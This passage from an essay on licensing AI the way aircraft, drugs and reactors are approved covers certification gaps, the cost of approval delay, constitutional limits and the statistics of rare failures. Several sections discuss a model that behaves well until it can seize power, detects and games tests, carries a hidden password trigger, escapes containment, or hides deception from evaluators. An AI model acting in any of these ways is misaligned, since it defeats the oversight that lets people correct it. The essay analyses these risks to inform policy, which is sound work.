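An aircraft's certification basis, the list of requirements it must meet, is useful only if an aircraft that meets them all is very likely to be safe. Nobody knows how to write such a list for a general-purpose model. *Certified Safe*, which supports certification, calls this perhaps the most threatening problem for its scheme.

Unforeseen harms are one reason to certify AI as aircraft are certified, just as they are a reason for an AI version of the FDA. Regulators also tend to assume that nothing can be much worse than the worst thing that has already happened. Two dangers that look acceptable separately may be unacceptable together. Tests also go out of date, because new models master most of them within a few years.

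Amodei reports a related problem from Anthropic, which has had a voluntary safety policy since 2023. He says fixed lists of requirements for future models have repeatedly worked out badly. Items that hardly matter can take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out to be missing. A company can rewrite its own policy more easily than a legislature can rewrite a law.

One answer is that aviation's list has never been complete either. In 2007 the FAA wrote special conditions for the lithium-ion batteries in the Boeing 787, which its existing rules didn't adequately cover. Boeing estimated that a battery cell would overheat and vent less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013 it happened on two aircraft within ten days, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. Nobody died, and the FAA grounded the aircraft. The FAA, an experienced regulator, had identified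 the new feature and written requirements for it, but still approved a battery that was far more dangerous than Boeing had estimated.

The system coped because the FAA doesn't rely on the list alone. It can refuse a design that meets every requirement if it finds some other feature unsafe, and it can ground an aircraft it has already approved. An AI regulator could have both powers. The power to refuse for an unlisted reason would directly address the incomplete list, but it is also the kind of discretion that Anthropic's framework would let lawmakers rule out. A regulator could misuse this power, but requiring it to publish its reasons and allowing a quick appeal to a court would reduce that risk without forcing it to ignore unlisted hazards.

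A regulator can also shorten the list by narrowing what it permits. The FAA doesn't allow a light aircraft to fly into icing conditions unless its maker has shown that the aircraft can cope with ice. *Certified Safe* proposes different requirements for different kinds of release, so a model used only by a company's own trusted staff might face fewer rules on bias than one open to the public. This works well for a model that sorts invoices and has no other access to the world, but much less well for a public chatbot, because its main selling point is that people can use it for anything.

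Even with these answers, aviation has an advantage over AI, because the A380's 32 special conditions came on top of thousands of established requirements and engineers understood most of the aircraft from earlier ones. With a frontier model, nearly everything would need a special condition. The first certification bases for AI would therefore miss more dangers than the FAA's do, and *Certified Safe* accepts that early ones may have to state broad principles instead of exact pass marks. Regulators could reasonably start with such a basis if they expected gaps and limited the damage that a missed danger could do.

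The FAA did something like this when it let the 787 fly again in April 2013, although investigators had not established what had caused its batteries to overheat. Boeing had put more insulation between the battery cells and enclosed each battery in a steel box that vented smoke outside the aircraft. The FAA accepted containment in place of an explanation because a strong enough box holds a battery fire whatever caused it. An AI developer could also contain a model, for example by cutting it off from outside networks or having a separate system check its actions. But a capable model might find a way around those barriers, so the regulator would have to test them against the model they were meant to contain.

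## The case against approval gates, and the case that they are too weak

Opponents of approval gates base much of their case on patients harmed by waiting for new drugs. These patients may have no substitute, whereas passengers flew on other aircraft while the FAA kept the Boeing 787 grounded in early 2013. The opponents expect an AI regulator to harm many more people through delay. Other critics think gates are far too weak. They fear that an AI system able to overpower its makers could pass every stage, and that nobody could then correct the mistake.

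### The victims of delay

Kevin Hassett, who runs the White House's National Economic Council, said the Trump administration was considering releasing advanced AI models only after someone had proved them safe, "just like an FDA drug". The White House soon played the remark down. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay written in response, begins with beta blockers, which treat high blood pressure and other heart conditions. The FDA approved the first of them, propranolol, three years after it became available in Europe, and took years longer to approve it for high blood pressure. The essay cites estimates that delays to these drugs caused thousands of deaths a year.

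Officials who approve a lethal drug face public anger, but the families of people who died waiting seldom know that a treatment existed. An agency that responds to blame will therefore refuse too much. The essay predicts the same from an AI regulator, but the losses would be greater because holding back one model could delay help for doctors reading scans, banks detecting fraud and engineers finding security flaws. The FDA can weigh a drug's risks against its benefits for a stated use, but a general-purpose model has no single use to weigh. A drug also typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop, whereas a model is often obsolete in 10 to 15 months.

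The comparison with medicine overstates the harm of delay in one respect. When more than 1,000 people protested outside the FDA's headquarters in 1988, many AIDS patients had little else to try. Someone who waits for a new AI model can keep using the old one, so they miss only the improvement between the two. If a regulator held every model for three months, users would stay three months behind, without falling further behind at each release. The gap would grow only if the delay also kept developers from using each model to build the next.

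### What happened after 1962

The best-known attempt to measure the cost of approval concerns the 1962 amendments, which made drug companies prove that their drugs worked. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman found that companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law and about 16 a year in the eight years after. Peltzman fitted a model to the earlier period, mainly using the size of the drug market, and it predicted that the higher rate would have continued without the law.

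The law could still have been worthwhile if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors stop prescribing a drug when they find it doesn't work, so sales of useless drugs should fade after a few years. But sales of pre-1962 drugs showed little sign of fading faster than sales of later ones. He concluded that the law had mostly kept out drugs that worked, and that it cost patients about as much as a 5 to 10% tax on prescriptions.

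Later evidence weakened this conclusion. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) compared the United States with Britain, which did not yet require proof of effectiveness. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. The American law can't explain the British decline, so researchers may have been running out of easy discoveries.

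Doctors are also worse at spotting useless drugs than Peltzman assumed, because many patients recover even when a drug does nothing. The FDA asked outside experts to review the drugs it approved between 1938 and 1962. By 1984 it had judged more than 1,000 of about 3,400 products ineffective.

A comparison of ordinary years is also of little use for judging protection against rare disasters. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, around 1960. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept it off the American market, though she did so under the older safety law, not the one Peltzman studied. His study remains good evidence that approval rules delay useful products, but it is much weaker evidence that the delay isn't worth it, especially for AI, where people fear accidents rarer and larger than the thalidomide disaster.

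### Resilience instead of permission

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) objects to gates for a different reason. The two Princeton computer scientists group licences with chip export controls and bans on publishing model weights, as attempts to limit who can have powerful AI. They doubt that such limits will last, because many organisations know how to build capable models, the cost keeps falling, and criminals can ignore a licensing law. A government would need increasingly harsh enforcement to maintain the limits. If someone leaked a model anyway, a society that had relied on them would have few other defences.

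Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing to limit harm wherever it comes from. Someone who wants to make a pathogen needs materials and equipment, whether the instructions came from an AI model or a library, so companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders and governments can track dangerous materials. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend early warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They also consider estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe too poorly grounded to justify requiring a licence.

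Their reasons for calm include staged approval without a regulator. Customers will try an AI system on small tasks before trusting it with important ones, so they will never let a robot run a factory if it steals when told to fetch paper clips quickly. This works for failures that customers can see and that harm them. A company that uses a model to sort invoices will soon notice mistakes in the invoices, but it has no reason to check whether the same model would help a stranger make a pathogen.

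Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) asks supporters of restrictions where they would stop, and whether they would require approval for every model or limit where researchers can move. The American government once tried to control encryption software and investigated a programmer under arms export law. It later backed down, and encryption now protects online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan are more comfortable with voluntary testing before release, because it can give defenders time to prepare.

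They acknowledge that some of the measures they recommend, such as encouraging open release of models, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They also admit that resilience requires many agencies to cooperate and spend money, and that the US government has done little of either.

### Capture, liability and a voluntary review

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, suspects the companies' motives. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he thought someone had orchestrated an Anthropic researcher's resignation, which set off new calls for reform. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to restrain.

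Approval can favour large firms, which can pay lawyers and survive a delay that would bankrupt a start-up. In medicine, small biotechnology companies discover many new drugs but often sell them to larger ones before the expensive late trials. An AI law could exempt small developers, as Anthropic's framework would, although that protects them only until they grow. A rule that suits Anthropic can still prevent a disaster, so the company's motives don't settle whether its proposal is sound. If the plan is an attempt at regulatory capture, it has made little progress. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes its reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

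Sacks would rely on product liability instead, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Europe is moving that way, with strict liability rules that start on 9 December 2026. Under strict liability, victims of a defective product don't have to prove that its maker was careless. This gives companies a good reason to prevent harms they could pay for. It does less to prevent the largest harms, because a company worth $500 billion can lose only that much, even if it causes a $5 trillion disaster.

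Federal policy currently asks AI developers to cooperate but does not require them to get permission. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the models with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The draft that Trump rejected in May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

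Unlike the FDA's 30-day review before a first human trial, this review gives the government no power to stop anything. The order makes participation voluntary, sets no pass mark and provides for testing only cyber capabilities. It also states that the section on frontier models doesn't authorise mandatory licensing, though Congress could still pass a licensing law.

Even this was a sharp change for an administration that had largely left AI companies alone, as *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) pointed out. Later that month, *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reported, citing Politico, that some AI executives who had backed deregulation now called Trump's ad hoc crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed. A country without a licensing law can still put heavy pressure on its AI companies, and can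 do so without published standards or a right of appeal.

### What the Constitution allows

The essay against an FDA for AI also claims that requiring drug-style approval for a tool that produces speech may be unconstitutional. Mark and Scher, who want to restrict dangerous models, take this objection seriously but think a well-drafted law could survive a constitutional challenge.

In the 1990s an American court treated a researcher's encryption code as speech, partly because people could read and discuss it. Mark and Scher expect courts to give similar protection to the algorithms that engineers write to train a model, and to text that people produce with the model. They think the model's weights probably don't qualify, because weights are numbers that instruct a machine and nobody uses them to express ideas.

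If the First Amendment does apply, a licence becomes a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before it happens. Courts allow some licensing schemes of this kind on four conditions:

- The law sets clear standards for granting or refusing a licence.
- The agency decides promptly.
- The applicant can go to court.
- The government bears the burden of justifying a refusal.

The last condition reverses the main principle of drug approval. A regulator would have to show that a model was dangerous, when the reason for the law might be that nobody understands the model well enough to tell. To meet the requirement for clear standards, the law would also have to name the behaviours a developer must explain and the predictions the explanation must get right. A law that only required developers to "understand" their models would leave far too much to officials.

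The four conditions apply only to rules based on the content of speech. A test of whether a model breaks out of a closed network looks like a rule about conduct, but a test of whether it writes instructions for a pathogen depends on the content of the text, so a court might require the rule to be narrow and serve a compelling purpose. Mark and Scher point to a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on certain help to terrorist groups without proof that the groups were about to attack. They think courts would accept a similar argument more readily about biological weapons than about losing control of AI.

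A president probably couldn't create the scheme alone, because in recent years the Supreme Court has required Congress to clearly authorise any agency decision of great economic or political importance. The agency would then have to write its rules. The White House can take 90 days to review a proposed rule, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment (or 180 for a complex rule), and the White House can take another 90 days to review the final version. If every step takes its full time, the process lasts 7 to 12 months, not counting the drafting. Mark and Scher advise Congress to exempt the agency from much of this procedure.

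### When waiting is worth the cost

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) use an economic model to study when a society should hold back a promising but dangerous technology. Each industry in the model can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, and if it does, some industries that have switched can't switch back. The damage is proportional to how good the technology has become, on the assumption that a more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it.

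Suppose the new technology suits every industry equally well. An industry should then switch only when

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − gₙ)]

Here N and O are the industry's yearly output with the new and old technology. The left side is what the industry gains this year by switching, and the right side is the expected loss. μλη is the chance that the technology is the disastrous kind (μ), times the yearly rate at which a disaster would then occur (λ), times the chance that the industry couldn't go back (η). The bracket is the lasting loss from being stuck with the new technology, which is the old technology's lost output plus the damage in excess of the new technology's output. Damage is δ times N, gₒ and gₙ are the growth rates of the old and new technologies, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future.

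In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% and η is 50%, so μλη is 0.5% a year. They set the discount rate ρ at 4% and the old technology's growth rate gₒ at 2%. Suppose the damage in an industry would be three times its output, and the old and new technologies are currently equally good. If the new one improves by 2.6% a year, the expected loss from using it for a year is about 0.96 years' worth of output. At 3.8% a year, the loss is about 5.25 years' worth, because the damage would grow almost as fast as people discount it.

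So when a disaster would be very damaging, a technology that improves faster should generally spread more slowly. In the example, the best path takes about 40 years to reach every industry at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one. These durations depend heavily on the gap between ρ and gₙ, and nobody knows either figure well, so they are illustrations, not forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that if damages are small, faster improvement speeds up adoption.

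Without regulation, companies would adopt the technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage it causes. One remedy in the paper is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen. This is closer to approving particular uses of AI than to approving models.

The model's weakest assumption is that society grows more confident as time passes without a disaster, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarises a reply by the economist Joshua Gans, who argues that people can't find out how AI affects jobs or misinformation until they use it. A pause may therefore teach them nothing, so the argument favours releasing AI sooner. Gans makes an exception for irreversible harms. A small first release addresses both concerns, because people can learn from it while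 any irreversible harm is limited.

In the model, twenty years without a disaster would lower μ from 20% to about 8%. If researchers could justify the same drop by examining how the technology works, that would provide roughly as much reassurance as waiting twenty years.

### A failure that nobody can learn from

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the economy survives a disaster. But Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that if anyone used current methods to build a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people at nearly every mental task, humanity would not survive.

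Training rewards a system for its behaviour, they argue, and instils whatever internal drives happen to produce that behaviour. Those drives may produce quite different behaviour when circumstances change. For example, evolution favoured human ancestors who sought out sweet, energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sweeteners with no calories. A superintelligence with similarly misdirected drives would compete with people for resources they need, and people would lose.

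On this view, testing can't settle the matter because every test takes place before the system is able to seize power. A system that behaves well while it is weak may do so because its drives are harmless, or because it understands that misbehaving wouldn't yet work. Testing which is true would require giving it a real chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which can't be brought back for repairs. Engineers have lost many probes even though they understand the physics far better than anyone understands how neural networks work.

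Carpenter and Ezell worried that an AI disaster might leave nobody able to tighten the rules afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to cause such a disaster. They want an international treaty to halt work towards superintelligence and require monitoring of anyone with more computing power than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024.

Narayanan and Kapoor call deception by AI "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and point out that defenders can examine a model's internals. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in effect, that nobody can read those internals well enough. Their argument also depends on the step from weak to dangerous systems being hard to survive. If abilities grow gradually and bad drives cause small accidents first, developers will get warnings, though a repair that works in a weak system might still fail in a stronger one.

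People who favour regulation have a milder version of this dispute among themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that good safeguards solve most problems with today's systems. But Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, while Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's best practice "woefully inadequate".

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both pioneers of neural networks, signed the statement.

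Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put a similar idea into a bill in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes prison terms of up to 20 years and a "corporate death penalty". The bill would cover systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, and any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. On a strict reading, the second category might include models already on sale.

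The bill also contains an approval gate. According to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, it would pause other advanced AI development until a new department had set rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment. Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass in the Congress that ends in January. Sanders and Casar evidently think gates can work below a certain level of capability but not above it. But developers often learn what a model can do only by training it, so the ban would need tests too.

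### When a gate amounts to a ban

Supporters of an understanding requirement can reply to people who want prohibition that the requirement would also stop development immediately, while setting a condition for resuming it. A law could forbid training a more capable model until the developer can explain what causes the dangerous behaviours of the last one and prove the explanation by predicting new results. Nobody can do this today for a frontier model. The October statement also combines a halt with conditions for ending it, one of which is scientific consensus.

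In 1976 California passed a law like this for nuclear power, which barred new plants until the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of high-level waste. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983. For more than four decades nobody met the condition, and no company started a new plant in the state.

The two approaches still differ in who can end the ban. Legislators have to vote to repeal a prohibition, but a regulator can decide that a condition has been met. The NRC's behaviour at Shoreham is a reason to worry that a regulator that wanted to approve a system could accept a weaker explanation or shorten the list of behaviours. But a conditional ban does give companies a reason to pay for interpretability research, which a permanent ban hardly does. Opponents of licensing can accept that such a gate is really a ban and object to it for that reason.

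People on all sides also differ about liberty and how much risk is tolerable, but much of the argument depends on five questions of fact.

1. Can testing alone show that a system is safe enough? If it can, requiring an explanation as well mostly adds delay. Yudkowsky and Soares think no test can do it for a superintelligence.
2. Does behaviour in a limited trial predict behaviour in mass use? Drug-style approval needs this to be true, and so does Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in cautious customers.
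3. Does the danger begin before the first approval? If a model can be dangerous while its developer is still training it, permission to release it comes too late.
4. Does approval still hold after the system changes? If it doesn't, regulators must either review each change or restrict who can make one.
5. Can anyone judge the evidence competently and in time? Critics of the FDA expect a slow and timid agency, but a court deciding a liability claim or an official enforcing a ban would need expertise too.

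## Can testing alone show that a system is safe enough?

The best possible result of a safety test is no failures, but how much that proves depends on how many trials the testers ran.

Suppose a product fails in a fraction *p* of uses, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the failure rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

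(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so *p* is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* trials with no failures.

A trial of 3,000 patients with no cases of liver failure rules out rates above about 1 in 1,000. If ten million people then took the drug, up to 10,000 could suffer liver failure without contradicting the trial. To lower the bound to 1 in 100,000, the company would need a trial of 300,000 patients, again with no cases. A single case would raise the bound by more than half, to about 4.7 divided by the number of patients.

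### A billion flight hours

Aviation has good reason to limit catastrophic failures to one in a billion flight hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many systems that could fail. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that one system meets the limit would take three billion hours without a failure, or 1,000 aircraft flying non-stop for more than 340 years.

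In a 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli looked for a way around this. They took a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, or about ten billion hours between failures on average. Ten copies of the system running side by side would take about 114,000 years to produce one failure, and ten thousand copies would take 114 years.

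They then asked whether engineers could instead extrapolate from how a program improves as people find and fix its bugs. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued perfectly, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes. But each bug would take about four times as long to find as the one before, because the remaining bugs rarely show up. At ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

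Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by working out how much confidence a failure-free record justifies. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for *t* hours without failing should put the chance of another *s* failure-free hours at t/(t + s). After a thousand failure-free hours, the observer should give the program even odds of running another thousand without failing, but only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of running another million.

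Anyone who wants to claim more has to bring strong beliefs to the test and justify them. Littlewood and Strigini went through the usual justifications and found each one weak:

- If a development method has produced ultra-reliable software in all eight of its past projects, the estimated chance that it will do so in the ninth is still only 90%, by their formula (n + 1)/(n + 2). Few methods have a record even that good.
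- Resemblance to an older, trusted program helps only if someone can measure the resemblance, and nobody knows how.
- A mathematical proof covers a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.
- Two programs written by separate teams fail together more often than chance would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. The same problem could arise when an AI developer uses one model to check another.

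Combining these helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude required. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that engineers might build ultra-reliable software but be unable to know it was that reliable until people had used it for a very long time.

There are exceptions. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that those who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Butler and Finelli describe another exception, in which a system receives only one input a day in service and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second. They could then test it to the aviation target in about 16 months. Flight-control software takes ten or more inputs a second, so this exception doesn't help aircraft makers, but it might be somewhat useful to AI developers.

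### A trillion queries

If an AI service answers a billion queries a day and society will tolerate one disastrous answer a year, the highest acceptable failure rate is 1 in 365 billion. To show that the service meets that rate, the developer would need, by the rule of three, about 1.1 trillion test queries without a disaster, or three years of the service's entire traffic.

At a tenth of a cent to run and grade each query, the test would cost $1.1 billion. A large AI company could afford that, but the test would have more serious problems. The queries would have to match real use, in the right proportions, and no record of real use exists before a product is released. The grading would also have to catch every disastrous answer, and an automatic grader that couldn't recognise one kind of disaster would miss it across all trillion queries. The result would also mean little if the model could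 detect that it was being tested and behaved differently because of it.

The developer can reduce the number of tests needed by testing only the dangerous kinds of query. Suppose one query in a million concerns pathogens. The service then gets 1,000 such queries a day, or 365,000 a year, and about 1.1 million tests without a failure would be enough, which is feasible. This resembles Butler and Finelli's exception, because testers can run the dangerous inputs faster than they arrive in service.

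But this works only if the other 999,999 queries in each million can't lead to the same disaster. A user might split a question about a pathogen into pieces that look like chemistry homework. To leave those queries out of the test, the developer needs a reason to think they are safe, based on knowledge of the model or of how people could misuse it. Attackers also don't choose their queries at random. Someone who finds a wording that defeats the model's safeguards can reuse it and share it with others.

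### Forecasting failures from a small sample

A developer can also try to learn more from each query. If a model refuses a dangerous request, a normal test records a pass. But language models pick words partly at random, so the same request might produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this chance for each query and use the highest values to predict the highest chance in a much larger set of queries.

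Their method relies on a pattern in those highest values. Suppose the worst of 100 test queries has a 1 in 100 million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros has halved, from eight to four. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 will produce a harmful answer once in 100 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 once in ten. The logarithm of the highest probabilities thus follows a power law in the number of queries. Jones and colleagues fit this law to the ten riskiest queries in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

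The researchers tried this on several Claude models, with requests for instructions to make 10 chemicals and 9 biological substances. Using 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast how likely the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 was to produce harmful output. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but some large misses raised the average error to a factor of about 50. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, and these occurred 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Most of these results concern the chance of one particular harmful sentence. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers counted any answer that contained a key term as a success. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

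They also looked at 100,000 sets of instructions that a business might give a model, such as telling it to act as a health assistant. They forecast which would lead it to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error was about 5 percentage points. They acknowledge that a model's choices on such questions may not match what it does without a list of options.

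This is real progress, because a developer can use it to anticipate failures that no test has yet produced. But it depends on three strong assumptions: that the queries in use are of the same kind as those in the test, that attackers do not adapt to the model, and that the regularity continues beyond the range anyone has checked. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, while going from 1,000 test queries to a year of the imaginary service's traffic requires a factor of 365 million. They think the method could work for much larger releases, but checking that would require running the tests it is supposed to replace.

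*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, a 2026 follow-up, deals mainly with the computation needed to measure each query's risk. It tests its forecasts by using 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to predict the risk in the other 70%, so it extrapolates by a factor of little more than two.

The method also can't forecast a failure with a hidden trigger. If a model behaves perfectly until a query contains a certain password, every test query without that password has a risk of zero, so there is no trend to extend.

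### What regulators do when trials run out

Drug, nuclear and aviation regulators all face the limit that the rule of three describes. They may all turn to mechanism or process where direct trials can't supply the evidence, which we can check against the table.

| Claim | Can a trial show it? | What the regulator accepts |
|---|---|---|
| A new drug helps patients with a common disease | Yes | Trial results, even if nobody knows the mechanism |
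| A treatment for anthrax works in people | No, for ethical reasons | Animal studies and a reasonable understanding of the mechanism |
| A drug doesn't kill 1 patient in 30,000 | Not at normal trial sizes | Monitoring after approval |
| A novel reactor survives a burst pipe | Not on a working plant | Predictions checked against experiments, or a prototype under extra precautions |
| An airliner can climb on one engine | Yes | A flight test |
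| Flight software causes a disaster less than once in a billion hours | No | A very careful development process, with no failure rate |

The Animal Rule, the nuclear rule for novel designs and the DO-178C software standard all fit the generalisation, but rare side effects don't. Chloramphenicol, an antibiotic from the 1940s, causes fatal bone marrow failure in roughly 1 patient in 30,000. To rule out a risk that high, a company would need a trial of 90,000 people with no cases. The FDA doesn't ask for such a trial, or for a theory of the drug detailed enough to replace it. It relies on monitoring after approval, which is defensible because the harm falls on one patient at a time.

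Aviation software fits the model of staged approval only loosely. Littlewood and Strigini complained that following guidelines on good practice falls far short of showing that a program meets the billion-hour limit. *Design for Validation* reports that when Britain certified the Airbus A320, which depends on software to fly, an official at its aviation authority admitted that the authority could not fully verify the software. The A320 and its later versions have since had an excellent record over hundreds of millions of flight hours, but nobody had that evidence when the first passengers boarded.

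Under British nuclear regulators' guidelines, which Littlewood and Strigini describe, a company could never claim that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good the software was. About 30,000 tests without a failure can support a claim at that limit. If the plant needed to be safer, the company had to add a separate safety system that didn't rely on the same software. Boeing's steel box for the 787 battery similarly reduced how much depended on a battery that nobody fully understood.

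Regulators generally ask for evidence about how a system works or how it was developed when a single failure could kill many people before anyone could respond. When harm arrives slowly and in small pieces, they accept some uncertainty and monitor for problems after approval. In either case, they may also reduce how much safety depends on the uncertain part. A regulator could therefore treat bad tax advice from a chatbot much as the FDA treats rare side effects, but it should treat help with causing a pandemic more as the NRC treats a core melt.

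### The case for accuracy over explanation

In 2019 the philosopher Alex London made a good case that people are too quick to demand explanations of medical AI, such as systems that look for disease in scans. Critics wanted doctors to prefer simpler models they could understand, even if those models were less accurate. London replied that medicine has always relied on treatments nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked.

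Treatments based on plausible but wrong theories have harmed and even killed patients. For decades surgeons removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would keep the cancer from returning. Trials eventually proved it wrong. Researchers also had reasons to think that high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A would prevent lung cancer, but in a large trial the people who took them got more lung cancer and died at a higher rate. London concludes that when people know little about causes, careful testing is more trustworthy than theory. A hospital that chooses a less accurate system because it is easier to explain will miss diseases that a more accurate one would have caught.

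The argument for relying on testing alone is strong for systems that read medical scans. A hospital can compare the system's answers with confirmed diagnoses in a few thousand patients, which is enough to tell whether its error rate is 5% or 8%. The argument doesn't extend to a failure that must happen less than once in 365 billion queries, because a few thousand cases can't show that a failure is that rare.

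London also wants regulators to limit each system to the tasks on which testers have confirmed its accuracy, much as a drug is approved for particular uses. General-purpose models can't meet this condition. A developer that accepted it for a frontier model would have to give up most of the uses it sells the model for.

One of London's own examples can be used against his argument. Researchers trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it rated people with asthma as lower risk than others. The prediction was correct, because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. London says the network did what it was trained to do, and that the mistake would be to use its predictions for a different purpose, such as deciding who needs intensive care. He is right, but a hospital could easily make that mistake with a system that had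 passed every accuracy test. People recognised the danger in this case because they could see how asthma affected the predictions.

Even imperfect explanations may help people use a system well. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that approximate accounts of a black-box system can make doctors working with it more accurate. This benefit depends on a doctor being there to question the system's answers, and no one fills that role when an AI agent works alone.

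### The case for testing the developer's understanding

In 2023 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, proposed testing both how well developers understand their models and how the models behave. He was concerned that checking a capable model for deception could be harder than preventing deception from arising, because a model that is already deceptive may be trying to avoid detection.

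Hubinger does trust behavioural tests of what a model can do, because a model trained directly on a task would have trouble hiding its ability. Pretending to have good intentions is much easier. He therefore suggested that as behavioural tests showed a model to be more capable, its developer should have to show a deeper understanding of it. He also worried that if governments adopted purely behavioural standards, models that passed would come to be considered safe, and companies would lose their reason to look for deception that the tests couldn't find.

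The weak point, as Hubinger says, is that nobody knows how to measure understanding. He considered two ways.

One approach is to ask developers to predict how a model will behave in new situations. But a developer could predict thousands of ordinary cases correctly and still be wrong about the one that matters. For example, a model might be set to misbehave only when its input contains the factors of a very large number. Testers who can't factor the number can't produce that input, so every prediction they check will be correct.

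The other is causal scrubbing, a technique from the AI safety group Redwood Research. Researchers state which parts of a network they think produce a behaviour, then scramble what that explanation treats as irrelevant. The explanation passes if the behaviour survives. An explanation that every part of the network matters also passes, because it leaves nothing to scramble, and Redwood has worked on ways to penalise such uninformative answers. Causal scrubbing also checks an explanation only on a chosen set of inputs, so it can miss rare cases, as ordinary testing can.

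London and Hubinger disagree less than they seem to. London warns against trusting untested explanations, which doesn't conflict with Hubinger's call for testable ones. They disagree about cases where there is no good explanation. London thinks measured accuracy is then the best evidence available, but Hubinger thinks it isn't enough for a sufficiently capable model.

### What interpretability adds to a release decision

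Developers now use interpretability in some pre-release audits, though most of the evidence still comes from behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 judges the risk from biological weapons mainly by what the model can and can't do. It treats the model as able to help with known weapons but not new ones, partly because testers found the same disqualifying weaknesses in it as in an earlier model. It rates the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misbehaviour as low.

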